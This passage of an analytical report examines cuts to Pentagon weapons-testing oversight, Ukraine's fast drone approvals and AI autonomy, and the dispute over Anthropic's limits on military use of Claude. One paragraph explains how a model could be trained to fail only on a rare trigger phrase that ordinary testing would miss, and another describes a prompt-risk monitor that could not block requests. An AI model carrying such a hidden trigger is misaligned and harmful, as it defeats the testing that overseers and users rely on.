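The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing and that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. DOT&E decided that the rest no longer needed oversight, and only those could have gained much time from the change. In July 2025, for instance, DOT&E stopped overseeing a chemical weapons detector, but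 the detector had completed its main operational test almost a year earlier. The Army's new rifle may be a better example of a programme that gained time. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that DOT&E stopped overseeing the rifle's operational testing, even though earlier rifle failures had helped lead to the office's creation.

DOT&E approved 87 individual test plans in fiscal 2025, up from 65 the year before, and 28 overall test strategies, up from 24. The earlier figures are from DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024. Many of the 2025 approvals probably came before the cut, because the fiscal year ended in September, only four months after it. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the smaller office worked faster.

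DOT&E refused just one test strategy in each of those years, so outright refusals can have delayed very few programmes. Slow negotiation is a more plausible source of delay. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that test strategies go through many drafts to make sure they leave out nothing important. Counts of approvals do not include the weeks that each draft takes.

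Two cases in the annual report show more directly what was delaying programmes. In August 2025 military testers assessed the cyber defences of the Pentagon's Microsoft office software without DOT&E, which was too short of staff to observe. The Pentagon lost an independent observer and, as far as the report shows, saved no time. The F-35 fighter received no new combat capability in fiscal 2025, mainly because its software was too unstable or incomplete for most operational tests, a problem that cutting oversight staff would not have fixed.

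By February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 fast-track programmes known as the middle tier, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. The office can hardly be slowing the other 95 or so, yet GAO has found growing evidence that the middle tier does not deliver faster. DOT&E's staff fear that the services may use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

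### What the cut cannot show

A programme could move faster in 2026 for many reasons besides the cut. In November 2025 Hegseth reorganised how the Pentagon buys weapons, saying he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The Barrier Removal Board followed in January, the war with Iran began in February, and budgets changed too. To separate the effects, an auditor could match the programmes that DOT&E chose to stop overseeing with similar ones that stayed on the list, and compare how long each waited for tests or approvals once it was otherwise ready.

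It is equally hard to show that the cut has done harm. GAO reports that DOT&E's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, now have more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They told GAO this raises the risk that troops will receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. Military Times points out that GAO found no confirmed case of this. But a fault that nobody documents will not appear in an audit, and serious faults in a new weapon may take years to surface.

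The officers see gaps in expertise, including in electronic warfare, which is worrying because early testing did little to prepare the Switchblade for Russian jamming. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, though the office set up new units for cyber and space.

*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, and that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to explain. Without those reports, it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether weapons are failing more often. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E judged 4 of 11 systems (36 percent) operationally effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years, but with so few systems, chance alone would produce a result at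 least this low about one time in five.

### The former directors' reply

Schmidt and Guertin (2025) responded to Hegseth that September in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They agree that large trials followed by months of repairs are too slow for software that changes constantly, but they object that Hegseth removed the people before anything could replace them. "Cutting human testers before reliable automated tools exist" could, they argue, leave the Pentagon with neither.

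They want more automated and continuous testing, as software companies already do. Suppose engineers change the code that steers the Army's drone. Computers could run the old and new versions through 10,000 simulated missions overnight and list those in which the new version did worse. Testers would then use their few live flights to test the conditions in those missions. This would shorten testing without missing more faults, provided the simulator is accurate in the conditions that matter.

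Schmidt and Guertin would also let frontline units try small updates alongside proven equipment, in a controlled and reversible way. This suits navigation updates much better than target recognition, where a unit could undo a faulty update but not a strike it had already caused on the wrong vehicle.

The two former directors' plan still needs experts to validate the automated tools, and they insist that no "black-box algorithm" should certify a weapon without human judgement. Artificial intelligence might eventually let a small office do the work of a large one, but the Pentagon cut the office before AI could do that.

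In their 2026 paper, Schmidt and Guertin add that validated results from developmental tests could count towards operational findings. If the Army's drone needed 299 flights without a failure and 100 suitable developmental flights counted towards that total, testers flying five missions a week would save 20 weeks. Those flights would have to use the same software under realistic conditions, and testers would have to count failures as well as successes.

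DOT&E's new leadership wants much the same. In its annual report, the office proposes using data from contractors, developmental tests and early use in the field, and breaking down the "silos" between kinds of testing. The former directors and their successor disagree more about how many people the work requires than about how to do it.

### Four ways to test sooner

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a separate review published in December, compared Pentagon policy with how leading companies bring complex products to market quickly. It looked for four practices, all of which can save time while keeping the evidence:

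- Involve testers early. Testers who help plan the purchase can make sure the contract gives them the data they will need. Air Force officials working on the T-7A training jet struggled to get such data promptly.
- Test iteratively. If engineers test each version of the drone's camera as they build it, they can fix a blurred image before the factory has made 500 cameras.
- Use digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to the real system, and digital threads, which link its design, requirements and test results. A twin can show which flights would teach testers most, and a thread can show which old results still apply after a change.
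- Get users' feedback repeatedly. A soldier who tries the controls in the first year may find a confusing screen that would otherwise fail the operational test in the fifth.

In the model of delay, early and repeated testing reduces the time repairs take, while digital twins and better access to data shorten the tests. But a digital twin, like any simulator, must represent the real system accurately. DOT&E refused a single test strategy in fiscal 2025, and it did so because the programme lacked the resources to validate its simulations.

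GAO found parts of the four practices in the Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases. The practices were largely missing from the rules for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons. The services' own policies and the plans of the programmes GAO examined also largely lacked them.

In 12 of its 13 recommendations, GAO asks the Pentagon's central testing officials, the Air Force, the Army and the Navy to change their policies to require the same three things: testers' input into acquisition strategies, iterative testing with digital tools, and continuing input from users. In the last, GAO asks the Pentagon's acquisition chief to require testers' input as well. The Pentagon and services agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Navy did not want to require formal agreements on users' feedback, and plans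 only to recommend that managers invite fleet representatives to planning teams.

As of March 2026, all 13 remained open. The Pentagon expected to revise its central testing policies by the end of 2026, the Army and Navy planned most of their changes for 2027, and new acquisition policies were not due until January 2028. Although the cut to DOT&E took effect within days, it will take years to make these changes, which might let fewer testers do more.

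### How fewer testers can mean longer waits

A major programme still needs DOT&E's approval for its test plan, so a smaller office could become a bottleneck. When an office is already busy, even a small loss of capacity can cause much longer delays. Suppose seven test plans arrive in an average month, close to DOT&E's rate in fiscal 2025, and the staff can review nine. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from arrival to approval is 1 ÷ (9 − 7), or half a month. If the office loses a sixth of its capacity and can review only 7.5 plans a month, the average time quadruples to 1 ÷ (7.5 − 7), or two months.

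DOT&E can avoid such a queue by overseeing fewer programmes or examining each one less closely. It has shortened its list, but not by enough to match the loss of staff. Before the cut, it oversaw about 2.1 programmes for each authorised civilian post. After the cut, the ratio was about 5.8 with 30 posts and 3.8 with 45. These ratios leave out the lost contractors, who did much of the analysis. Ending their contracts also disrupted access to test data for about two months, according to GAO. No public record shows how long programmes now wait for approval, so it is unclear whether the extra work has led to delays, shallower reviews or both.

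Testing can be short of equipment as well as people. DOT&E expects a shortage of F-35s equipped for operational testing, because the programme has not modified enough of them in time. It also reports that the newest long-range weapons need more airspace than test ranges have, and that the Pentagon needs more trained teams to stage cyberattacks. For autonomous systems, it wants simulated ranges and places where many drones can fly together safely, with radio frequencies set aside for them. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) had already listed modern infrastructure and a trained workforce among the requirements for better testing.

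## Ukraine's shortened weapons approvals

Hegseth cut the number of people who oversee tests. Ukraine's government went further after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, dropping some of the trials that a new weapon had to pass and leaving others to manufacturers. Approving a drone once took one to two years and can now take two weeks. If lighter testing and approval requirements speed up military AI, the effect should be visible in Ukraine.

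### From state trials to a file of documents

Kateryna Bondar, who has advised the Ukrainian government, describes the old procedure in CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*. A prototype went through factory tests and then state trials. A military commission then compared the results with the original requirements. Finally, officials gave the weapon a NATO stock number, a step called codification, and approved it for operation.

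A new weapon now needs only that last stage, and the approval is valid only in wartime. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of military equipment samples* sets out the steps:

1. The manufacturer writes a test programme and carries it out, if necessary on a military range.
2. It sends the ministry five documents, including a list of what the weapon can do and a test report with evidence for each claim.
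3. Officials check the papers, and a commission compares the test results with the claims.
4. If the commission recommends it, the weapon gets a stock number.

The standard has changed along with the procedure. Where the old commission checked weapons against the military's requirements, the new one checks only whether a weapon does what its manufacturer says, so a company can pass by promising less.

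Small drones and jamming equipment have an even simpler route, in which a General Staff directorate does the necessary tests and issues the approval itself. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry announces introduction of simplified procedure for admission to operation*, officials can rely on a joint test by several departments or just study the characteristics the manufacturer declares. In the second case, a drone could apparently reach troops without a government test flight.

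| Check | Earlier rule | Current rule for small drones |
|---|---|---|
| Factory tests | Required | Still required |
| State trials | Required | A joint test or a study of the manufacturer's claims |
| Proof that the military needs the product | Required | Dropped in 2026 |
| State quality inspection | Required | A manufacturer's certificate is enough |
| Military flight rules | Applied | Dropped for single-use drones and those up to 15 kg |
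| Full adoption into service | Before large-scale purchases | Postponed until after the war |

Some of these changes removed a wait without removing any evidence about the weapon. The ministry used to assess a product only after a state customer had confirmed a need for it, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense simplifies codification*. The government dropped that condition in March 2026. The condition may have still applied to drones after that, because on 25 November the prime minister announced that drone makers no longer had to wait for officials to determine the need, according to Ukrinform's *Кабмін спростив кодифікацію нових зразків дронів, РЕБ та вибухових речовин*. In the model of delay, ending this wait lowers *T*, the time spent on testing and approval, but does not change *d*, the chance of finding a flaw.

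Replacing state inspections with a certificate probably lowers *d*. The manufacturer takes full responsibility for the product's safety and condition, according to Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*. But a company with a sale at stake has less reason than an inspector to look hard for faults.

It is unclear how the rules apply to AI that changes after approval. The ministry generally requires new tests when a manufacturer improves a weapon's performance or changes its operating conditions, but its guidance does not mention software updates or retrained models.

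### Is two weeks typical?

Steckler puts the new approval time at "as little as two weeks", which sounds like a minimum. CSIS reported in January 2025 that approvals for drones and jamming equipment "often" took no more than two weeks, while others could take up to three months. Two weeks therefore seems common for drones, but neither source gives an average. The official limit fell from 20 days to 10 in 2024 and applies only if the manufacturer's documents are complete, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*.

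The reduction from 1–2 years to 10 days is also somewhat exaggerated. The old figure includes factory tests, while the new official period starts only after the manufacturer has finished its tests and submitted the report.

Approval was never the longest stage, as CSIS's estimates for the whole process show.

| Stage | Before 2022 | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | 3 to 6 months | Weeks to a few months |
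| Concept and prototype | 3 to 20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1 to 2 years | Often 2 weeks for drones, up to 3 months for other weapons |
| Contract | 6 months to 1 year | 1 to 6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2 to 5 years | 3 months to 1 year |

The old stages add up to between 7 and 29 years, of which testing and approval took 7 to 15 percent. Without an approval stage, the fastest project would still have taken nearly six years. About a fifth of the military research projects under way in 2020 had already been running for 20 years or more, and government sources told CSIS that many were mainly a means of corruption. Most of the time saved came from turning to private companies that already had working products. The two columns also cover different weapons, since the old one includes missiles and the new one is mostly drones built from commercial parts.

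Units can still wait more than two weeks for a drone approved in two weeks, because approval guarantees neither an order nor funding, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Кодифікація не гарантує контракту*. Some of the early delay came from leaders' reluctance rather than from procedure. Defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that Ukrainian leaders at first resisted both first-person-view and fibre-optic drones because they seemed low-tech.

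### Testing at the front

Units now find out in combat much of what state trials used to reveal. They report problems directly to engineers, some of whom work near the front and adapt their products as Russian jamming changes. Units also choose many of their own drones. In January 2025 the government began giving ground units $60 million a month to buy the ones their commanders found most effective, according to The Washington Times (2025). One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." A company whose drones fail can therefore lose customers quickly.

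Combat use produces evidence about a drone much faster than a test range does. Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler. If units flew one model 50 times a day, it would complete 299 missions in six days, while the hypothetical American programme would need more than a year. Drones at the front also face real jamming, which the Switchblade's early tests had not prepared it for. Steckler reports that several American companies whose drones had done badly in Ukraine succeeded after they began developing and testing them on the battlefield.

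But combat is a poor way to test weapons. When a drone disappears, its pilot may not know whether jamming, a software fault or a bad battery caused the loss. A unit that switches to another model may not warn the next buyer about the first one.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026) reports 650 models newly approved between January and 22 September, about 17 a week, but not how many the ministry refused or later withdrew. CSIS gives no failure rate for approved drones. Steckler describes friendly fire and radio interference as widespread, but does not count incidents or casualties. These sources therefore cannot show whether fewer trials led to more losses. The old trials would probably have missed some of the interference too, because it arises when hundreds of systems operate close together.

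### How far autonomy has spread

"AI drone" can mean several things in Ukraine. Steckler's account from August 2026 supports the following comparison.

| Kind of drone | What the software does | Spread | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | A person flies the drone to its target | The large majority | Jamming, and the supply of skilled pilots |
| AI guidance in the last stretch | Keeps the drone on a target the pilot has selected, even if the link drops | Many first-person-view drones | Low precision and weak onboard computers |
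| Wider autonomy | Recognises targets, navigates without GPS or coordinates several drones | Some functions are in use, but every system still needs at least one pilot | Unreliable judgement and navigation, and immature swarming |

AI has spread quickly in supporting roles. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (Bondar, 2024) described it as still experimental. By August 2025 Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said it was in use "virtually everywhere", though he warned that it made mistakes.

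Guidance for the last stretch of a drone's flight spread because it helps a lot and costs little. CSIS reports that AI navigation and targeting software raised the success rate of strikes by cheap drones from about 20 percent to as much as 70 percent. Steckler adds that the strikes are still imprecise, so a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it.

Suppose a drone costs $700 and a guidance module adds $300, the price that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law charges. At a 20 percent success rate without the module, each success costs an average of $3,500 in drones. At a 70 percent rate with the module, each success costs about $1,430. The module pays for itself if it raises the success rate above 29 percent. If 14 of the first 20 flights succeed, a commander can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is above 49 percent. That is enough evidence to justify buying the module, but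 20 flights are too few to show much about a mistake that happens once in 100 missions.

Wider autonomy has spread much less. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting, even though soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. The army is short of time, so it probably would not train so many people if software could replace them. Better software needs computers, sensors and batteries that are hard for small drones to carry. Navigation by camera works best at high altitude, where the software can compare the view with satellite images, but first-person-view drones fly low. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, which sells autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated".

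Many units have dealt with jamming more simply, by using drones controlled through fibre-optic cables. Of the 650 models approved by September, 231 used these cables, almost as many as the largest group, strike copters, with 238. These figures count models rather than drones in use, and the ministry does not list AI-guided drones separately.

Ukraine approves drones quickly, urgently needs ones that resist jamming, and had no restrictions on developing or deploying military AI when CSIS studied the country. Yet people still fly its drones, mainly because they fly them better than the available software does. Dropping test requirements would therefore probably not give the Pentagon small, fully autonomous drones any sooner. Larger aircraft may be different, since they can carry better computers and sensors.

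### When a short test makes sense

The model of delay shows why Ukraine was right to shorten testing for cheap drones. Testing saves time only when *T* is less than *d* × *p* × (*L* − *E*). If half of new designs have a serious flaw (*p* = 0.5) and tests catch 80 percent of flaws (*d* = 0.8), the longest test that still saves time depends on how hard a late repair is.

| Situation | Late repair (*L*) | Early repair (*E*) | Longest test that saves time |
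|---|---|---|---|
| A unit at war switches to another cheap drone | 1 week | None | 3 days |
| A manufacturer redesigns a cheap drone during a war | 3 months | 1 month | 24 days |
| A manufacturer repairs an expensive aircraft | 24 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| A peacetime army stores a cheap drone for four years before finding the flaw | 51 months | 1 month | 20 months |

With these illustrative numbers, a two-week approval is worthwhile if the manufacturer has to redesign the drone, but too long if units can switch to another model. A one-year approval would lose time in both cases. For an expensive aircraft, seven months of tests could be worthwhile, because an air force cannot quickly replace a squadron with another model.

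Ukraine took much longer to field expensive aircraft than drones. Steckler notes that the United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters, but the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine could not fly them consistently for several more months, during which there were crashes linked to pilot error. The F-16 had been in service for decades, so the delay reflects training and integration more than testing of the aircraft.

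A low price alone does not justify a short test either. Steckler recalls that the US Army issued untested body armour in the early 2000s. Armour costs far less than an aircraft, but a soldier who discovers a fault in combat may not survive to report it. Ukraine's approach works best when a failure means losing only the drone.

In peacetime, an army gets little of the feedback that Ukraine relies on. A drone with a weak radio link can sit in a warehouse for years before anyone tries to jam it. Waiting also does less harm, since the army doesn't need the drone right away. The army could copy part of Ukraine's method by buying small batches and flying them often against its own jamming teams. Ukraine will face this problem too, because officials expect every weapon to go through full adoption once the war ends. The ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight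 months of 2026, so the postponed trials could create a long queue.

The presence of civilians affects this calculation more than the drone's price does. If an autonomous drone attacks the wrong object in 1 mission out of 100, it would make about three wrong attacks over 299 missions at the front. Above a trench line that civilians have fled, those mistakes might waste three drones, but in a town they could kill families. The unit might also keep using the drone because it doesn't know about the mistakes. If guidance software takes over when the video link fails, the pilot may never see what the drone hit.

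## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's other suppliers

Ukraine lets drone manufacturers choose which claims to make about their drones, then checks only those claims. In the United States, the AI company Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses of its model, Claude, it would not permit. The Pentagon rejected the limits, cut the company off and turned to its rivals. The dispute is a good case for examining whether strict standards shift military work towards suppliers with weaker ones.

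### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for military customers always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

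| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon's AI office awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" |
| 24 February 2026 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 26 February | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology |
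| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California blocks the measures before her |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to pause a parallel designation |
| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

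The argument began over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened either to label Anthropic a national security risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. The two threats are hard to reconcile. After Amodei refused, Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed that wider ban.

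The military could not stop using Claude immediately. Trump allowed six months to phase it out, and the day after his order, Central Command was using Claude to generate targets in Iran. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Which objections tests could answer

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. Good enough test results could resolve that concern. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". A more accurate model would not resolve that objection and might strengthen it.

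| Anthropic's objection | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Models are too unreliable to pick and attack targets alone | Trials under realistic conditions |
| Autonomous weapons lack proper oversight and guardrails | Tests of the whole system, and rules for commanders |
| A model might collect more about Americans than its user intended | Tests that look for this fault |
| The law lets the government buy Americans' data without a warrant, and AI can combine the data into a picture of a person's life | A new law |
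| Mass domestic surveillance is wrong | No test result |

Suppose Anthropic and the Pentagon had agreed that Claude could control a weapon after the 2,995 faultless trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Anthropic replaces its models rather than updating them, so testers would have to repeat at least some of the trials for each new one. Testing would be slow, but the agreement would specify when Anthropic's limit could end. Amodei says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept.

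The weapons limit also reflected a concern about abuse, not just reliability. In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed autonomous weapons as well as surveillance. Making autonomous weapons more reliable would not ease the fear that a government could turn them on its own people.

### Lawful use and reliable use

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide, within the law, how the military uses what it buys. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, called "all lawful purposes" a common-sense request and said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If so, the limits would have restricted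 the Pentagon little at first, and the dispute was largely about who gets to set them.

Michael gave a more practical reason. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A crew defending a ship against missiles has no time for such a call. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. But Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) argues that uncertainty alone is a problem when a mission depends on a supplier that reserves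 control over lawful uses.

In a January email to the Pentagon, Amodei replied that Anthropic had based its proposed limits on its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

Anthropic has the better argument on reliability, and the Pentagon has the better argument on surveillance policy. A model can fail at a lawful mission, so a promise to obey the law does not address reliability. But knowing how a model fails gives a company no special authority on surveillance policy, though it can still decline to sell. The two sides could have handled these issues separately. Anthropic could have given the Pentagon its evidence about failures and refused to vouch for the model in weapons, and the Pentagon could then have decided whether its own tests were good enough.

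If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", Directive 3000.09 would still have required tests for autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive more easily than it can change a signed contract.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic. One, Section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin, in California, ruled that open disagreement over a contract is not such a risk. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

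The other law, from 2018, covers manipulation by "any person", so the appeals court held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's view that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the risks. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and that a company openly enforcing its terms did not qualify.

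The judges also disagreed about the value of testing. Michael had warned that Anthropic could change how Claude behaved. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter an installed model, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new model before approving it. The government's record contained no discussion of why those tests would miss a hidden change. The appeals court replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, since it could not use AI "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shaped each version in training.

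The Pentagon's worry about sabotage is technically reasonable. If a developer trained a model to fail only when given a phrase that appears in one prompt in a million, testers who tried 10,000 ordinary prompts would have about a 99 percent chance of missing the fault. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Switching suppliers therefore changed whom the Pentagon had to trust but didn't make sabotage easier to detect.

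Lin's ruling removed one designation, but the one under the 2018 law still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in the department's systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". By late November the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse expected it to, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

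### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and the January strategy required "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts that wording without exceptions has weaker contractual limits than Anthropic had. It could still argue that a particular use is illegal, but it could not object to surveillance that the law allows.

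OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. He runs a competitor and had just lost the customer, so his remark is poor evidence of what the layer does. In principle, a technical safeguard could restrict the military more than Anthropic's terms did. The version of Claude made for national security users had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. A filter that refused requests would be a stronger barrier, unless the Pentagon could switch it off.

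On 13 March, employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the appeals court, in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures would discourage debate among the people who best understand how AI could go wrong. Such employees often learn of a model's faults before any customer does, so their silence would make military testing harder. But the employees who supported Anthropic were a tiny share of the industry's staff, and by the end of August the Pentagon's portal offered models from both OpenAI and Google.

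### How quickly the work moved

The Pentagon took hours to sign a new supplier but more than six months to replace Claude. In early March its chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a deadline that fell at the start of September. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The "fast-tracked migration" was still unfinished on 11 September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

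OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil for unclassified work in early July (Konkel and Kelley (2026), *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, "after months of security testing" (Tucker (2026), *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Testing may have caused the delay of about eight weeks, but contract talks or technical work could have too. xAI's Grok joined the same day, and Google's Gemini was already there (Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The portal can host several models, so ChatGPT and Grok might have joined even if Anthropic had stayed.

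The classified work is better evidence of displacement, because Claude was already doing it and would probably have continued. Government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and Anthropic's terms had included the same two limits for two years without the Pentagon calling the company a security risk. Then the Pentagon changed its policy on contracts.

The two courts disagree partly about whether the limits caused the break. The appeals court found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. If so, Anthropic lost the work because of its limits. Lin found that the government was punishing public criticism, and that it might quietly have made a deal afterwards. On her account, a company with the same limits and a less outspoken chief executive might have kept the work. The demand for "all lawful uses" came before the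 public quarrel, so the limits probably put the contract at risk by themselves, but they do not explain why the government tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

Those wider penalties also affected civilian work. One of Anthropic's partners, whose contract with it was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration. Even so, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, according to news reports cited by Lin.

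### Whether testing became weaker

The contractual limits almost certainly became weaker, but there is no public evidence that the tests did. The Pentagon and cloud companies had tested each new version of Claude by giving it prompts that resembled real work and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. If the Pentagon tested the replacements in the same way, the testing standard did not change.

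That standard may have been low for every supplier. Kane and Chaudhry describe the Pentagon as relying on vendors' benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the account in Lin's order. Both could be right if the Pentagon's tests cover security and general behaviour but not how well a model ranks targets. The account in the order comes from an Anthropic executive, although the government also relied on it.

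The migration gave the Pentagon an unusual chance to test whether replacing Claude lowered the quality of military AI. While it still had Claude, it could have given the old and new models the same 1,000 past targeting problems and had analysts grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. Twice as many serious errors from the replacement would have indicated a decline in quality, and half as many would have indicated an improvement, whatever the contracts allowed.

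The switch probably caused delays in any case, because Anthropic had already spent 18 months getting its clearance and Claude had the security approvals it needed for much of its work. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two limits had never held back the military's adoption of its models. The appeals court noted that restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. But in the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix.

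### New terms for every supplier

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, extends the dispute to the rest of the industry. It directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as targeting AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Officials may end a contract for convenience, without implying fault, or for default, which treats the supplier as in breach and can make it liable for the cost of a replacement.

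The memorandum also calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system. Anthropic's limits might have complied with such clauses, because the company had no technical control over Claude once the military had installed it. A filter that OpenAI controlled might violate them, even if OpenAI had agreed to every lawful use.

These terms could make suppliers less candid. Suppose a company finds that its model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers at night. Banning the model's use for identifying vehicles at night could now cost the company its contract. It could still warn the Pentagon, and the memorandum's requirement for reliable AI gives it a good reason to. But it might worry that officials would treat repeated warnings as obstruction. If it kept quiet, military testers would be more likely to miss the fault. A clause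 protecting suppliers that disclose faults would reduce this risk without giving them any say over operations.

The Pentagon's procurement guidance of 20 October 2026 implements Trump's order that language models bought by the government be truthful and politically neutral (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Compliance with the order is mandatory, but officials can adapt the guidance's templates to the risk of each purchase. One template helps officials choose what a supplier must disclose, another lists the documents bidders need to provide, and a third provides wording for the contract.

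Harper mentions no rule on use limits or on accuracy in military tasks. But the same method would work for reliability. Officials could require each bidder to list its model's known failures and the conditions in which the developer tested it. The guidance acknowledges that contractors further from the original developer generally know less about the model, so a company that builds someone else's model into targeting software may be unable to provide this information.

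## China, Russia and the exporters of autonomous weapons

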